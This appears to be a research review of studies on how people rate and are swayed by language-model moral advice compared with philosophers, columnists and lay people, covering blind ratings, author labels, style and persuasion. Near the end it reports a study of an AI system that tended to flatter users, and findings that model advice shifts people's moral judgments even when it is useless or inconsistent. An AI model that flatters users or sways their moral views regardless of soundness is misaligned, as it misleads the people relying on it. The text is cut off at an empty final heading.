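*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) directly compared answers from professional philosophers, ordinary people and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. 586 members of the public read pairs of answers to 12 new scenarios that mixed morally important facts with irrelevant ones. They judged which answer was better at picking out the important facts, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and noticing what further information would help.

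The philosophers did not score significantly above the ordinary people on any of these. Their lead was largest on reaching a clear conclusion, where the estimate implies that they would win about 52 per cent of direct comparisons. This may mean that philosophers are no better at everyday moral problems, or that the public does not notice when they are. The researchers also used only the best answer from each group for each scenario, which may have narrowed the gap. In any case, the result makes the comparison with Appiah less impressive. If raters like these do not rate philosophers more highly, matching a famous ethicist's ratings may be no harder than matching those of a thoughtful member of the public.

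The models did worse here than in the same team's earlier experiment, which used 12 scenarios from published research. In that experiment, all six did at least as well as ordinary people on every measure, and GPT-4o would have won about 58 per cent of comparisons on picking out the important facts. On the new scenarios, three of the six were significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out the important facts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won only about 41 per cent of comparisons. Kilov and colleagues attribute the drop to both the irrelevant detail in the new scenarios and the models' familiarity with published ones. The new scenarios changed both at once, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

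Letters to "The Ethicist" fall between the two sets of scenarios. They come from real people and include some irrelevant detail, but the writer has already decided what the problem is and usually ends by asking about it. The adviser therefore doesn't have to notice the problem first, as advisers in other situations sometimes do.

### Newer models and expert raters

Few researchers have repeated the blind comparison with an ethicist with newer models, in other languages or with expert raters. Even Meincke and colleagues, who published in 2026, tested GPT-4, and they told Knowledge at Wharton that they would be curious to see whether the results would change now. The advice from "The Ethicist" was all in English, and all the raters in Dillion and colleagues' studies were American. If GPT-4o succeeds by finding a cultural average, it might do less well with readers whose culture contributed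 less to its training data.

The closest parallel that used specialist raters comes from psychology. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated advice from GPT-4 and from the experts in a Swedish newspaper column without knowing its source. They judged GPT-4's advice comparable to the experts' or better, and could not tell the two apart. Clinicians are well placed to assess whether psychological advice is scientifically sound, but whether a moral conclusion is right is a different question.

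Medical ethicists have tried other kinds of test. Sokol (2026), in *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics*, recalls that ChatGPT scored 43 out of 44 on a test of honesty for clinicians. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a study that compared five models' answers to medical ethics cases with one bioethicist's opinions. Agreement with an expert is useful evidence, but this measure cannot show that a model's answer is better than the expert's, because it counts every difference against the model.

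Models from 2026 have done well on *MoReBench* (2025), which relies on philosophers in another way. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote its criteria for marking answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the criteria were partly to blame for these scores. Lazar also worked on the less flattering study with Kilov. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the criteria and found that 44 per cent were too narrow by the test's own rules. After the two models rewrote these, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

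Another AI model assigned those scores, so they do not replicate the human ratings. The revised test also hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, scored 90.2 per cent, and Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller one, scored 89.0. Most recent models may be able to cover the expected considerations. Zhu and Lazar point out that, without human answers marked in the same way, nobody can tell whether a score is better or worse than a person's.

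## What changes when people think a machine wrote the answer?

People trust a moral adviser less when researchers tell them it is a machine, even if the advice is word for word the same. Their ratings of the advice itself fall less, and in some experiments not at all. A small drop can still matter when a model's lead is small. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, people chose GPT-4's advice slightly more often than Appiah's when they did not know which was which, but slightly less often when they did. Studies in which people guess the author also find a penalty for machines, but guesses are much weaker evidence than labels that researchers assign at random.

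### Guessing the author

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked participants to judge who had written an answer and to say whether they agreed with it. The 60 scenarios came from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. Some have no moral stakes, such as whether to buy a new computer now or wait for a promotion. In "impersonal" dilemmas the harm happens at a distance, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In "personal" dilemmas the harm is direct, as when someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

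Thirty people answered the scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. Two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, answered each scenario 30 times. The researchers then recruited 230 other people, most of them in the UK, and told them they would see answers by both people and machines. Each participant read about 45 answers, one at a time, guessed who had written each, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct guess. The study appeared in August 2026, but the researchers had collected the ratings in early 2024, and both models are older than GPT-4. Garcia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of that generation of models.

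Participants guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time in the group that saw davinci-002's answers and 71 per cent in the group that saw davinci-003's. The newer model was easier to spot partly because it tended to repeat the question. When asked whether an act was appropriate, it would start its answer by stating that the act was or was not appropriate, and participants learned to take the word "appropriate" as a sign of a machine.

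Participants agreed more with the human-written answers on scenarios without moral stakes, showed no clear preference on impersonal dilemmas, and agreed more with the models' answers on personal dilemmas. But when the researchers sorted the answers by who participants thought had written them, in all three kinds of scenario participants agreed less with the answers they attributed to a machine.

Garcia and colleagues find it paradoxical that people prefer a model's reasoning in the hardest cases but believe that the reasoning they prefer came from a person. The researchers suggest that people favour humans as members of their own group. But the results for the personal dilemmas look less paradoxical when the groups are considered separately. The table gives each difference in agreement as Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical spread between participants. By convention, 0.2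 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Answers in the personal dilemmas | Preference for the model's answers | Penalty for answers believed to be a machine's |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.84 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| davinci-002, "humanised" | none | 0.40 |

Participants who saw davinci-003's answers clearly preferred them and usually recognised them, but did not clearly penalise answers they thought a machine had written. The clear penalty came from other participants. The davinci-003 group may still have applied a small penalty, because people who prefer a model's answers and can usually identify them should agree more with answers they attribute to a machine, and this group did not.

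The preference for davinci-003 may also have little to do with its reasoning. Agreement with the verdict made up half of the agreement score, and davinci-003 endorsed the harmful act in personal dilemmas less often than the human writers did. Someone who thinks it is wrong to push a man off a bridge would therefore agree with more of its verdicts, whatever they thought of its justifications. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), the preprint by Garcia and colleagues, said the models were much more utilitarian than people in these dilemmas. The published article corrects this and reports that neither model was more utilitarian than the human writers.

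### Shorter answers with typing errors

For the third row of the table, the researchers tried to disguise the machine's answers as human. They gave GPT-3.5 three human answers to imitate and had it rewrite davinci-002's answers in one or two short sentences of under 120 characters, with an occasional spelling mistake. GPT-3.5 made so many errors that the researchers had to correct about a fifth of the rewritten answers. A separate group of 77 of the 230 participants judged these "humanised" answers alongside the human ones.

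In the personal dilemmas, the disguise reduced participants' accuracy in identifying the author to less than 60 per cent, which was still better than chance. They no longer preferred the model's answers in those dilemmas, but they still agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written.

Garcia and colleagues think the preference disappeared because people respond to the linguistic quality of moral judgments. They may be right, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. The researchers rewrote only the answers of davinci-002, which participants had not clearly preferred even before the rewrite, and not those of davinci-003. Cutting an answer to 120 characters also removes reasons along with well-crafted wording, so the loss of either could have explained even a clear drop in preference.

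The surviving penalty, for the humanised answers in the personal dilemmas, is more informative because recognising the machine's answers cannot explain it. In the scenarios without moral stakes, participants agreed more with the human answers, so anyone who could recognise the machine's answers would agree less with those they attributed to a machine, even without a bias against machines. In the personal dilemmas, participants agreed about equally with the model's answers and the human ones, so something else connected what they believed about the author with what they thought of the answer.

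### Why a guess cannot show bias

Participants may have marked answers down because they thought a machine had written them, or they may have attributed answers to a machine because they already disliked them.

Suppose a participant reads 100 answers and agrees with 60, deciding on each before she thinks about who wrote it. She assumes that machines are bad at ethics, so when she has to guess the author, she attributes 30 of the 40 answers she disagrees with to a machine, but only 20 of the 60 she agrees with. She has then agreed with 20 of the 50 answers she attributes to a machine (40 per cent) and 40 of the 50 she attributes to a person (80 per cent). She appears to penalise machines heavily, but her assumption about them affected only her guesses, not her opinion of any answer.

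Paying participants for correct guesses gives them a reason to guess carefully, but those who believe that machines reason badly will still treat bad reasoning as a clue that a machine wrote the answer.

A third possibility is that one feature of an answer affects both whether participants agree with it and whether they think a machine wrote it. Vocabulary about costs and benefits is a good candidate. Garcia and colleagues found that participants tended to disagree with answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", and also took such words as a sign of a machine. A participant who dislikes weighing lives against each other, and expects machines to do it, would disagree more with answers they attribute to a machine, even if the supposed author had no effect on their judgment.

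Evidence from outside ethics shows that people infer who wrote a text from their own reaction to it. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rated poems and then judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. For every extra point they gave a poem on the seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge it human-written, regardless of who had written it. *Not our kind of crowd!* reports that partisanship distorts Americans' ability to identify political bots on social media.

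The closest moral example comes from *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025). In one of its studies, 377 people read about a gunman who will blow up an office unless an employee, James, kills a colleague at random. In one variant, the bomb threatens about 1,000 people instead of five, and in another, James becomes Julie. Of the four advisers, one always favoured the killing and one always opposed it. The third favoured it only when the bomb threatened 1,000 people, and the fourth only when James became Julie, a change that should make no moral difference.

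Participants rated how much they trusted each adviser before learning that AI might be involved, so a belief about the source is unlikely to have produced the ratings. They most trusted the adviser who always opposed the killing, and picked that adviser as the human more often than any other. Nearly half (48.5 per cent) picked the consistent utilitarian, who always favoured the killing, as the most likely AI. Dislike alone doesn't explain that choice, because participants least trusted the adviser who changed its mind over James and Julie. They seem also to have had a particular idea of how a machine reasons.

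### The same advice under different labels

To find out whether readers' beliefs about the author change their ratings, researchers have to control those beliefs. They can show everyone the same text and randomly tell each reader that either a person or a machine wrote it. Any difference in ratings beyond chance must then come from the label.

Myers and Everett did this in two other studies, with 1,008 and 1,030 people in the UK. Some participants read about expert human advisers who draw on extensive training, and others about artificial advisers that draw on machine learning. The advisers recommended what to do in dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding people hiding in a cellar. Each recommendation came with a short justification, which was the same for the human and artificial advisers.

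Participants trusted the artificial advisers less and were less willing to rely on them on other issues. They also placed more blame on anyone who followed an artificial adviser's recommendation. The second study, which added dilemmas such as whether to donate to a malaria charity or help pay for a classmate's guide dog, had the same three results. The difference in trust remained when the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the recommendation, although agreement predicted trust much more strongly than the label did.

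This is sound evidence that the label matters, but lower trust is not necessarily unfair. Calling someone trustworthy is partly a prediction about what they will do next time. Participants who agreed with an artificial adviser were less confident that they would agree with it again than participants who agreed with a human one. People can learn little about an adviser from a couple of sentences, so they have to rely on what they know about advisers of that kind. If a surgeon and a stranger give a patient the same advice about a knee, the patient is right to trust the surgeon more. The experts' "extensive training" may also have given them an advantage unrelated to being human.

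Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of human and robot advisers in military decisions, explained their doubts in writing. One wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Participants often refused to give the robot credit even when its advice matched their own views.

### Trust in the adviser and opinion of the advice

Myers and Everett's artificial advisers were fictional and gave only a brief reason. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used longer advice that GPT-4o had written. The dilemmas were ordinary, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger who would pay $300. The researchers told some of their 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT-4o and the others that it came from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy".

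Participants rated Shields's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's, at 57.6 against 51.1 on a 100-point scale. They also found him more trustworthy, but only when he recommended the unselfish option. The label made no detectable difference to how they rated the quality of the advice, though the sample was small enough to miss a slight effect. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same split for advice on societal and personal problems. What the advice recommended affected quality ratings far more than the label did, with advice for the unselfish option averaging 78.9 and advice for the selfish one 39.2.

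Other experiments have found that the label does affect opinions of the text. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, showed people advice by ChatGPT and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to another online worker. Participants who were told it came from ChatGPT rated it as less effective, less authentic and lower in quality. The supposed human had no special training, so respect for expertise cannot explain the difference. But the advice was on general topics, and people may care less about who is speaking when they assess a moral argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) partly tests that idea, because its participants assessed arguments for fallacies. They trusted comments with an AI label clearly less than comments with a human one.

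Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied the label and the real author independently, so their effects can be compared. The texts gave advice to a friend whose relationship may be ending because of cheating or a move abroad. People wrote 50 of them and GPT-4 wrote the other 50. Participants saw both kinds under a human label, an AI label or no label, and rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be with the advice. The table shows the average ratings from the 641 people in the first of two experiments.

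| Real author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

GPT-4's advice was rated higher than people's under every label, even when GPT-4's was labeled as AI and people's as human. Changing the label from human to AI lowered ratings of GPT-4's advice by 0.22 points and of people's advice by 0.12, but the effect of the labels fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance. GPT-4's average lead was 0.44 points, about twice the larger of those drops.

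Two features of the study limit this result. Festor and colleagues chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, so the AI label may have seemed less believable than usual. They also removed 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions, and the three groups ended up with 268, 218 and 155 people. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but these groups may no longer be similar after such uneven losses.

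Many people seem to pay little attention to labels. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), an early experiment on trolley dilemmas, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl attributed the same advice either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. Only 767 of 1,851 participants could later report correctly both who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers analysed only those 767 people, as planned. Results from people who noticed and remembered a label probably exaggerate its effect on everyone else.

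### Blind ratings and real use

People can rate a model's answers highly when they don't know who wrote them and still trust machines less than humans. When the answers are labeled, people also judge them by what they believe about the writer. Whether they still prefer the model's answer depends on whether its lead in blind ratings is larger than the penalty from the machine label. GPT-4's lead was larger than that penalty in the relationship study, but not in the comparison with Appiah.

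Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. The first group saw only the letters to "The Ethicist" and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 per cent of the letters. The second group read the human and GPT-4 replies, correctly labelled, and chose GPT-4's 46.8 per cent of the time. The third group read the replies without labels and chose GPT-4's 53.7 per cent of the time.

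The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent probably means that reading a model's advice overcomes much of people's reluctance, but the two groups answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather ask, whereas the second said which reply was more useful, and someone can find a chatbot's reply useful and still wish to hear from a person. The difference between 46.8 and 53.7 per cent is easier to interpret, because both groups read the same replies and answered the same question. Knowing the sources lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

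Participants in the second and third groups also rated each reply from 1 to 7. Without labels, GPT-4's replies scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could be due to chance. With labels, Appiah's scored 0.28 points higher. By the published estimates, the labels raised the ratings of his replies by 0.24 points and lowered those of GPT-4's by 0.15. The shift may therefore come partly from regard for a human expert, not only from bias against machines, and an anonymous member of the public might not have benefited in the same way.

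A seven-point shift is large compared with most of the leads in blind studies. Against the students, GPT-4 won 57 per cent of the votes for overall quality, so a penalty of that size would have left the two about level. The penalty might well have been different in that comparison, since students lack an expert's standing.

Blind raters also have beliefs about the author. Nearly all of Aharoni and colleagues' participants thought a person had written GPT-4's answers, and they may have credited that person with sincerity or experience they would not have attributed to a machine. The comparison was still fair because they assumed the same about the students' answers.

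The labelled condition is a better guide to how people will respond to a chatbot, because someone who types a question into ChatGPT knows that an AI is answering. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect on people's opinion of it, perhaps because they already knew. Warnings that described the flattery or its effects slightly lowered their moral trust in the system.

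Even the labelled experiments differ from real use, because researchers assign people to read a machine's advice, while chatbot users choose to ask for it. The people in Meincke and colleagues' first group who preferred a human expert for most of the letters would rarely take such a problem to a chatbot. Those who do ask a chatbot probably mind less than the average participant that the advice comes from a machine, so the experiments may overstate the penalty among actual users. Users also see a single reply to their own problem, without a philosopher's reply beside it.

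When a friend pastes a chatbot's advice into a message without saying where it came from, the reader will judge it much as a blind rater would. The blind condition is also better for assessing the answers themselves, since a label doesn't change how sound an argument is.

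## How much of the preference comes from style?

Style probably accounts for some of the preference, but researchers have not yet measured how much. An answer's style is its length, vocabulary and tone, as opposed to its verdict and reasons. In one experiment, changing a robot adviser's tone was enough to make it seem more moral. But an answer's recommendation can matter far more. GPT-4o wrote all the advice in Landes and colleagues' study, yet readers rated it far higher when it favoured the unselfish option. Style can matter more when two answers reach the same verdict, as GPT-4's and the student's did on the robbery.

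### A response to Aharoni and colleagues

In November 2025, Warren, Nichols and three colleagues published a response to the original study in the same journal, Scientific Reports. Its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, makes a causal claim, but the abstract only summarises how Aharoni and colleagues obtained and tested the ten pairs of answers. It mentions no experiment that changed the style but kept the reasons the same. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, cite the response as suggesting that specialised language and "advanced psycholinguistic features" lead people to see artificial agents as morally superior.

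To show that style drives the ratings, researchers would have to reword an answer without changing its reasons and see whether its ratings changed. Measuring the language of the original answers could not show this. Suppose GPT-4's answer has more long words than the student's in all ten pairs, and participants prefer it in eight of them. The long words could explain the preference, but GPT-4's answers may also mention the victim's rights more often, which would explain it just as well. Ten pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

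Aharoni and Nahmias, two of the original researchers, published a reply in the same volume. Aharoni and colleagues had already granted part of the criticism in the original article. They acknowledged that style and content may be hard to separate, because people use word choice to work out what an answer means, and therefore how good it is. They suggested that later studies might avoid language by collecting illustrations of people's moral responses. That would remove differences in vocabulary, but judges might then prefer the illustrations that were better drawn.

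### Does easy reading make an answer seem right?

People may think an answer is correct because it is easy to read. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the background and others in colours harder to read. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

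This experiment was about geography, and it varied how the text was printed rather than how it was written. Most people can only guess where Osorno is, so they have little to go on besides a vague feeling of ease. But someone reading about an armed robbery already has an opinion and can check the stated reasons against it. The effect may therefore be weaker for moral explanations, especially on easy cases.

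It is also doubtful that GPT-4's answers were easier to read. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) uses the complexity of vocabulary and grammar to gauge how much mental effort an argument demands. By that standard, GPT-4's answer about the robbery demands more effort than the student's. Its sentences average 19 words to the student's 15, and it uses longer words, such as "intimidation" and "perpetuates". On the Flesch reading-ease scale, which combines sentence length with syllables per word, the student's answer scores about 70, roughly plain English, while GPT-4's scores about 41, which is more typical of university-level text.

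Such formulas ignore how well a text is organised, and GPT-4's answer is better organised. But when the researchers asked how the human and machine answers differed, 40 per cent of participants ticked clarity, far fewer than ticked word choice or length.

### From intelligent to moral

There is better evidence for a halo effect. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had students watch an interview with a lecturer who spoke English with a foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, and they generally did not realise that liking him had influenced these ratings. A participant who thinks an answer is fair might likewise not realise that its vocabulary influenced that judgement.

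The effect can also involve morality. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite a 2018 study by Stellar and Willer in which people judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, even though they said moral character should not matter to job performance. The relevant question for GPT-4's ratings is whether seeming intelligent also makes it seem good.

Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 people to test whether people assume that a more intelligent AI is also more moral. In two of them, with 694 participants, people first rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral too. An earlier study had illustrated an AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research, so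 participants might have been giving it credit for helping people. To avoid this, the researchers described intelligence more generally in the later studies.

These experiments are the best evidence that people infer morality from intelligence, but they differ considerably from a blind rating of two paragraphs. Participants read descriptions of AI systems, not answers, and knew they were judging machines. Greater intelligence also made the AI seem more dangerous, whereas a generally good impression should have made it seem safer. Participants may have reasoned that a more intelligent machine would understand right and wrong better but could also do more damage. In one of the studies, Myers and Everett found that people expected a highly intelligent AI to be more moral than a less intelligent one, but not more moral than a human.

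GPT-4's ratings against the students were similarly uneven. The two tied on compassion, where GPT-4 should have led if participants had extended a good impression of its answers to every other quality. They may instead have thought that an intelligent author was likely to be fair and trustworthy. That is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but it doesn't replace examining what the stranger wrote.

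The evidence for a general impression is also mixed for robots. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks studied people's first impressions of humanoid robots that were doing nothing morally significant. Judgments of a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness tended to go together, but Banks calls the connection unstable.

### The traits and tone of an artificial adviser

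Liew and colleagues looked for similar connections in people's opinions of chatbots. They surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, about 94 per cent of them university students. Participants read dilemmas on subjects such as abortion, sexual consent and conflicts between religion and personal choice, and imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT for guidance. They then rated how intelligent, likeable, humanlike and alive chatbots seemed. They also rated perceived agency, which is how far a chatbot seems to act on its own intentions, and perceived morality, which is how well it seems able to tell right from wrong.

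Participants who found chatbots more intelligent or likeable also tended to rate them as more moral, but the links were small. With the other ratings held equal, participants who rated chatbots' intelligence one standard deviation above average rated their morality about 0.20 standard deviations above average. The figure was 0.21 for likeability and 0.28 for perceived agency. People who found chatbots humanlike or alive credited them with more agency, but these impressions had no clear direct link with perceived morality.

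Liew and colleagues suggest that there may be a halo effect. Their survey can't confirm it, because they did not vary any of the traits, and people who already thought chatbots moral may have rated them as more intelligent for that reason. Participants who rate everything generously would produce the same links. The survey is especially weak evidence about style, since nobody in it read an answer to a dilemma. The researchers also dropped a question about whether chatbots "communicate smoothly and elegantly", because it did not fit well with the other questions about seeming humanlike. They think students may expect any chatbot to communicate smoothly.

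Two experiments varied an adviser's style. In *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation worsens the acceptance of robo-advisors*, a robot gave recommendations in either a social or a functional manner. Participants found the social robot more human and more moral, but no more trustworthy, likeable or intelligent. Tone can therefore make an adviser seem more moral without making it seem more intelligent. Oddly, finding the robot more moral made participants less likely to follow its recommendations.

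*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China talk about stress with a chatbot for about six minutes. One version was warm and used emojis, while the other was formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave a prewritten recommendation on a moral dilemma. Warmth alone did not make it seem much more capable of moral emotions such as concern, nor did formality alone make it seem much more capable of moral choice.

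Participants tended to favor the style that suited the situation, which suggests that no single style raises moral ratings everywhere. When nobody's life was at risk, they tended to trust the warm chatbot more. In life-or-death cases, they credited the formal one with more moral agency and moral emotion, particularly when it recommended harming one person to save several. The conversation that established each chatbot's style was about stress, not ethics, which may have weakened the effect of style.

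Style could also help explain why GPT-4 had a larger lead over the students on moral transgressions than on broken conventions. A phrase like "a violation of the passerby's right to safety" suits an armed robbery, but similar language about a man who eats with his fingers in a restaurant would sound pompous.

### Length and formal vocabulary

A long answer can seem carefully considered. In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a proposed new exam. When the exam would not affect them, the students found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, they looked more closely, and extra arguments helped only if they were good.

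People who rate answers to somebody else's dilemma have little at stake, so they may resemble the students whom the exam would not affect. But Petty and Cacioppo's exam was not a moral issue, and they varied the number of arguments, not the number of words. An answer that gives more reasons differs in content as well as style, so a reader may prefer it for the extra reasons themselves.

GPT-4's answers were longer than the students' on average, but the longest answer in the study was a student's, at 560 characters, compared with 467 for GPT-4's longest. At least one pair therefore had a longer human answer, and it would be useful to know whether participants still preferred GPT-4's answer in such pairs. The strongest evidence that length doesn't fully explain the preference is still Howe and colleagues' second survey, which held GPT-4 to the columnists' word counts, though only some of its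 questions were moral.

Formal vocabulary is harder to assess, partly because it can backfire. In experiments published in 2006, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer replaced plain words in essays with longer ones and found that readers thought the authors less intelligent. The essays were not about moral questions, but the finding is a reason to doubt that long words always impress readers. Some readers will admire a phrase like "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm", and others will find it bureaucratic.

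Aharoni and colleagues tried to learn more from participants' written comments on why they thought a computer had produced an answer. Two trained raters recorded whether each participant had described the machine's answers as more formal, thorough, direct, intelligent or lengthy than the human ones. The raters didn't agree well enough on any of these qualities for the researchers to use the results. They agreed moderately well only on comments about rationality and emotion. So although many participants ticked word choice as a difference, it isn't clear what they had noticed about the words.

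### High ratings without explanations

Delphi, an AI system built to answer moral questions, is a useful contrast because it gave users verdicts without reasons. In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023) asked participants to question Delphi to find out whether it was morally competent and trustworthy. Some interacted with it as a humanlike robot and others as a web page. Participants rated both versions highly on moral competence, morality and trustworthiness, but faulted Delphi because it could not justify its judgments. They also had little intention of relying on such a system in future.

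An AI adviser can therefore get high moral ratings even if it is barely articulate. Delphi's users could ask about cases on which they already had firm opinions, and they may have rated it highly because it agreed with them. This makes it harder to attribute all of GPT-4's success to polished prose, since people can rate an answer highly just because they accept its verdict.

The complaint about missing justifications is more ambiguous. Delphi's users may, reasonably, have wanted to check whether it had reached its verdicts for good reasons. Or they may have just wanted the reassurance of an explanation, and a fluent but irrelevant one might have satisfied them. Momen and colleagues conclude that the lack of justifications was a shortcoming, but finding out which of these users wanted would require comparing versions of Delphi that gave good and bad justifications.

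### When the wording is part of the judgment

Style is often part of an answer's moral content, because choosing the right word can be part of seeing a case correctly. The man with the secret trust fund told his spouse that he worked as a consultant. One adviser might describe him as keeping his finances private and another as deceiving his spouse. "Deceiving" is more accurate, since he invented a job, and a reader who prefers that answer is responding to a better grasp of the case. Replacing "deceiving" with a blander word to make the two answers match in style would remove part of the moral judgment.

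Some differences in wording are only differences in style. In the robbery pair, GPT-4's point about the victim's right to safety and the student's point about the trigger both explain why the act is wrong even if nobody gets shot. A reader who prefers GPT-4's version is probably responding to how it sounds.

One way to separate style from content is to ask whether a feature of an answer could be wrong about the case. The word "deceiving" would be wrong if the spouse had known about the money all along, so moral vocabulary is partly content. Length and sentence structure can't be wrong about the case, so they are fairly safe to treat as style.

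That complicates Dillion and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's more moral and positive language could explain part of its lead over Appiah. Some of those moral words may have been decoration, but others may have identified something important in the letter. A count of moral words includes both, so it could overstate how much of the lead came from style. Garcia and colleagues' shortened, "humanised" answers raise the same problem, because the changes may have removed reasons as well as polish.

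Other evidence suggests that fluent prose is not enough. The language models that Kilov and colleagues tested did worse against ordinary people on new scenarios than on published ones, although they presumably wrote just as fluently about both. If raters had mainly rewarded good prose, the models should have done equally well against people on both.

However, Kilov and colleagues asked raters about specific skills, which may have directed their attention to the content. Aharoni and colleagues asked broader questions, such as which author was the better person. Raters had only two short paragraphs to go on, so they had to answer these questions largely from general impressions. GPT-4's lead over the students was also small enough that a modest effect of style could explain all of it.

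## Do AI moral explanations change what people judge to be right?

People who read or discuss a language model's moral advice tend to move towards it, and in two small experiments much of the shift remained two weeks later. But persuasion is a poor sign that the advice is sound, because models have moved people towards opposite answers to the same dilemma, and recommendations without reasons have shifted judgements about as much as those with reasons.

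### Rating, agreeing and changing one's mind

Landes and colleagues used a dilemma in which a laptop's owner can either keep a promise to an uncle or sell the laptop to a stranger for $100 more. Suppose three people read a chatbot's argument for selling to the stranger.

Ann finds the chatbot's argument clear and fair and gives it six points out of seven, but she still thinks the promise should be kept. Ben already wanted to sell to the stranger. He finds the argument clumsy but agrees with its conclusion, and his view doesn't change. Carla was certain that the uncle should have the laptop. She finds the argument glib and still disagrees with it, but she is now only fairly sure that she is right.

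People can rate an AI's moral explanation highly, or agree with it, without changing their judgment of what is right. A survey that asked only about quality or agreement therefore wouldn't show whether the explanation changed anyone's judgment. To detect that, researchers have to ask for people's judgments before and after they read the explanation, or give different explanations to different groups and compare their judgments.

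### ChatGPT on the trolley problem

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) first reported the trolley experiment in which participants often forgot who had advised them. The researchers had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed some participants an answer for the sacrifice and others an answer against it. Participants' judgments leaned towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

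Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80 per cent of participants said the advice had not influenced them. Many of them may have been right, since a group's average can shift when only a minority change their minds. But participants also reported what they would have answered without the advice, and those imagined answers leaned towards the advice too, so some people had evidently adopted its view and mistaken it for their own.

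### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues chose everyday dilemmas like the laptop sale, partly because few people ever have to decide whether to push a man off a bridge. In their first experiment, participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who had read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who had read unselfish advice. Participants were equally persuaded whether the advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or a philosopher, although they thought the philosopher more reliable. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, so the experiment did not compare a machine's arguments with a person's.

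In the second experiment, 490 people in the UK judged a dilemma and then tried out an adviser called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had told it to give useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then read sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma and judged it again.

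The useless version of AdviceAI persuaded people as well as the useful one, although people had rated its quality much lower before reading the final advice (−33 against 38, on a scale from −50 to 50). By the published estimates, selfish advice from either version moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option. Unselfish advice moved them the other way, by about 6 points with the useful version and 11 with the useless one, a difference that could be due to chance.

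Advice that people rate lower can also have a larger effect on their judgments. Participants thought AdviceAI was better and more trustworthy when it recommended the unselfish option, but its selfish advice shifted their judgments further. The selfish arguments weren't necessarily stronger. Most people probably started near the unselfish end, as they did in the third experiment, so they had more room to move towards the selfish one.

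### What do the reasons add?

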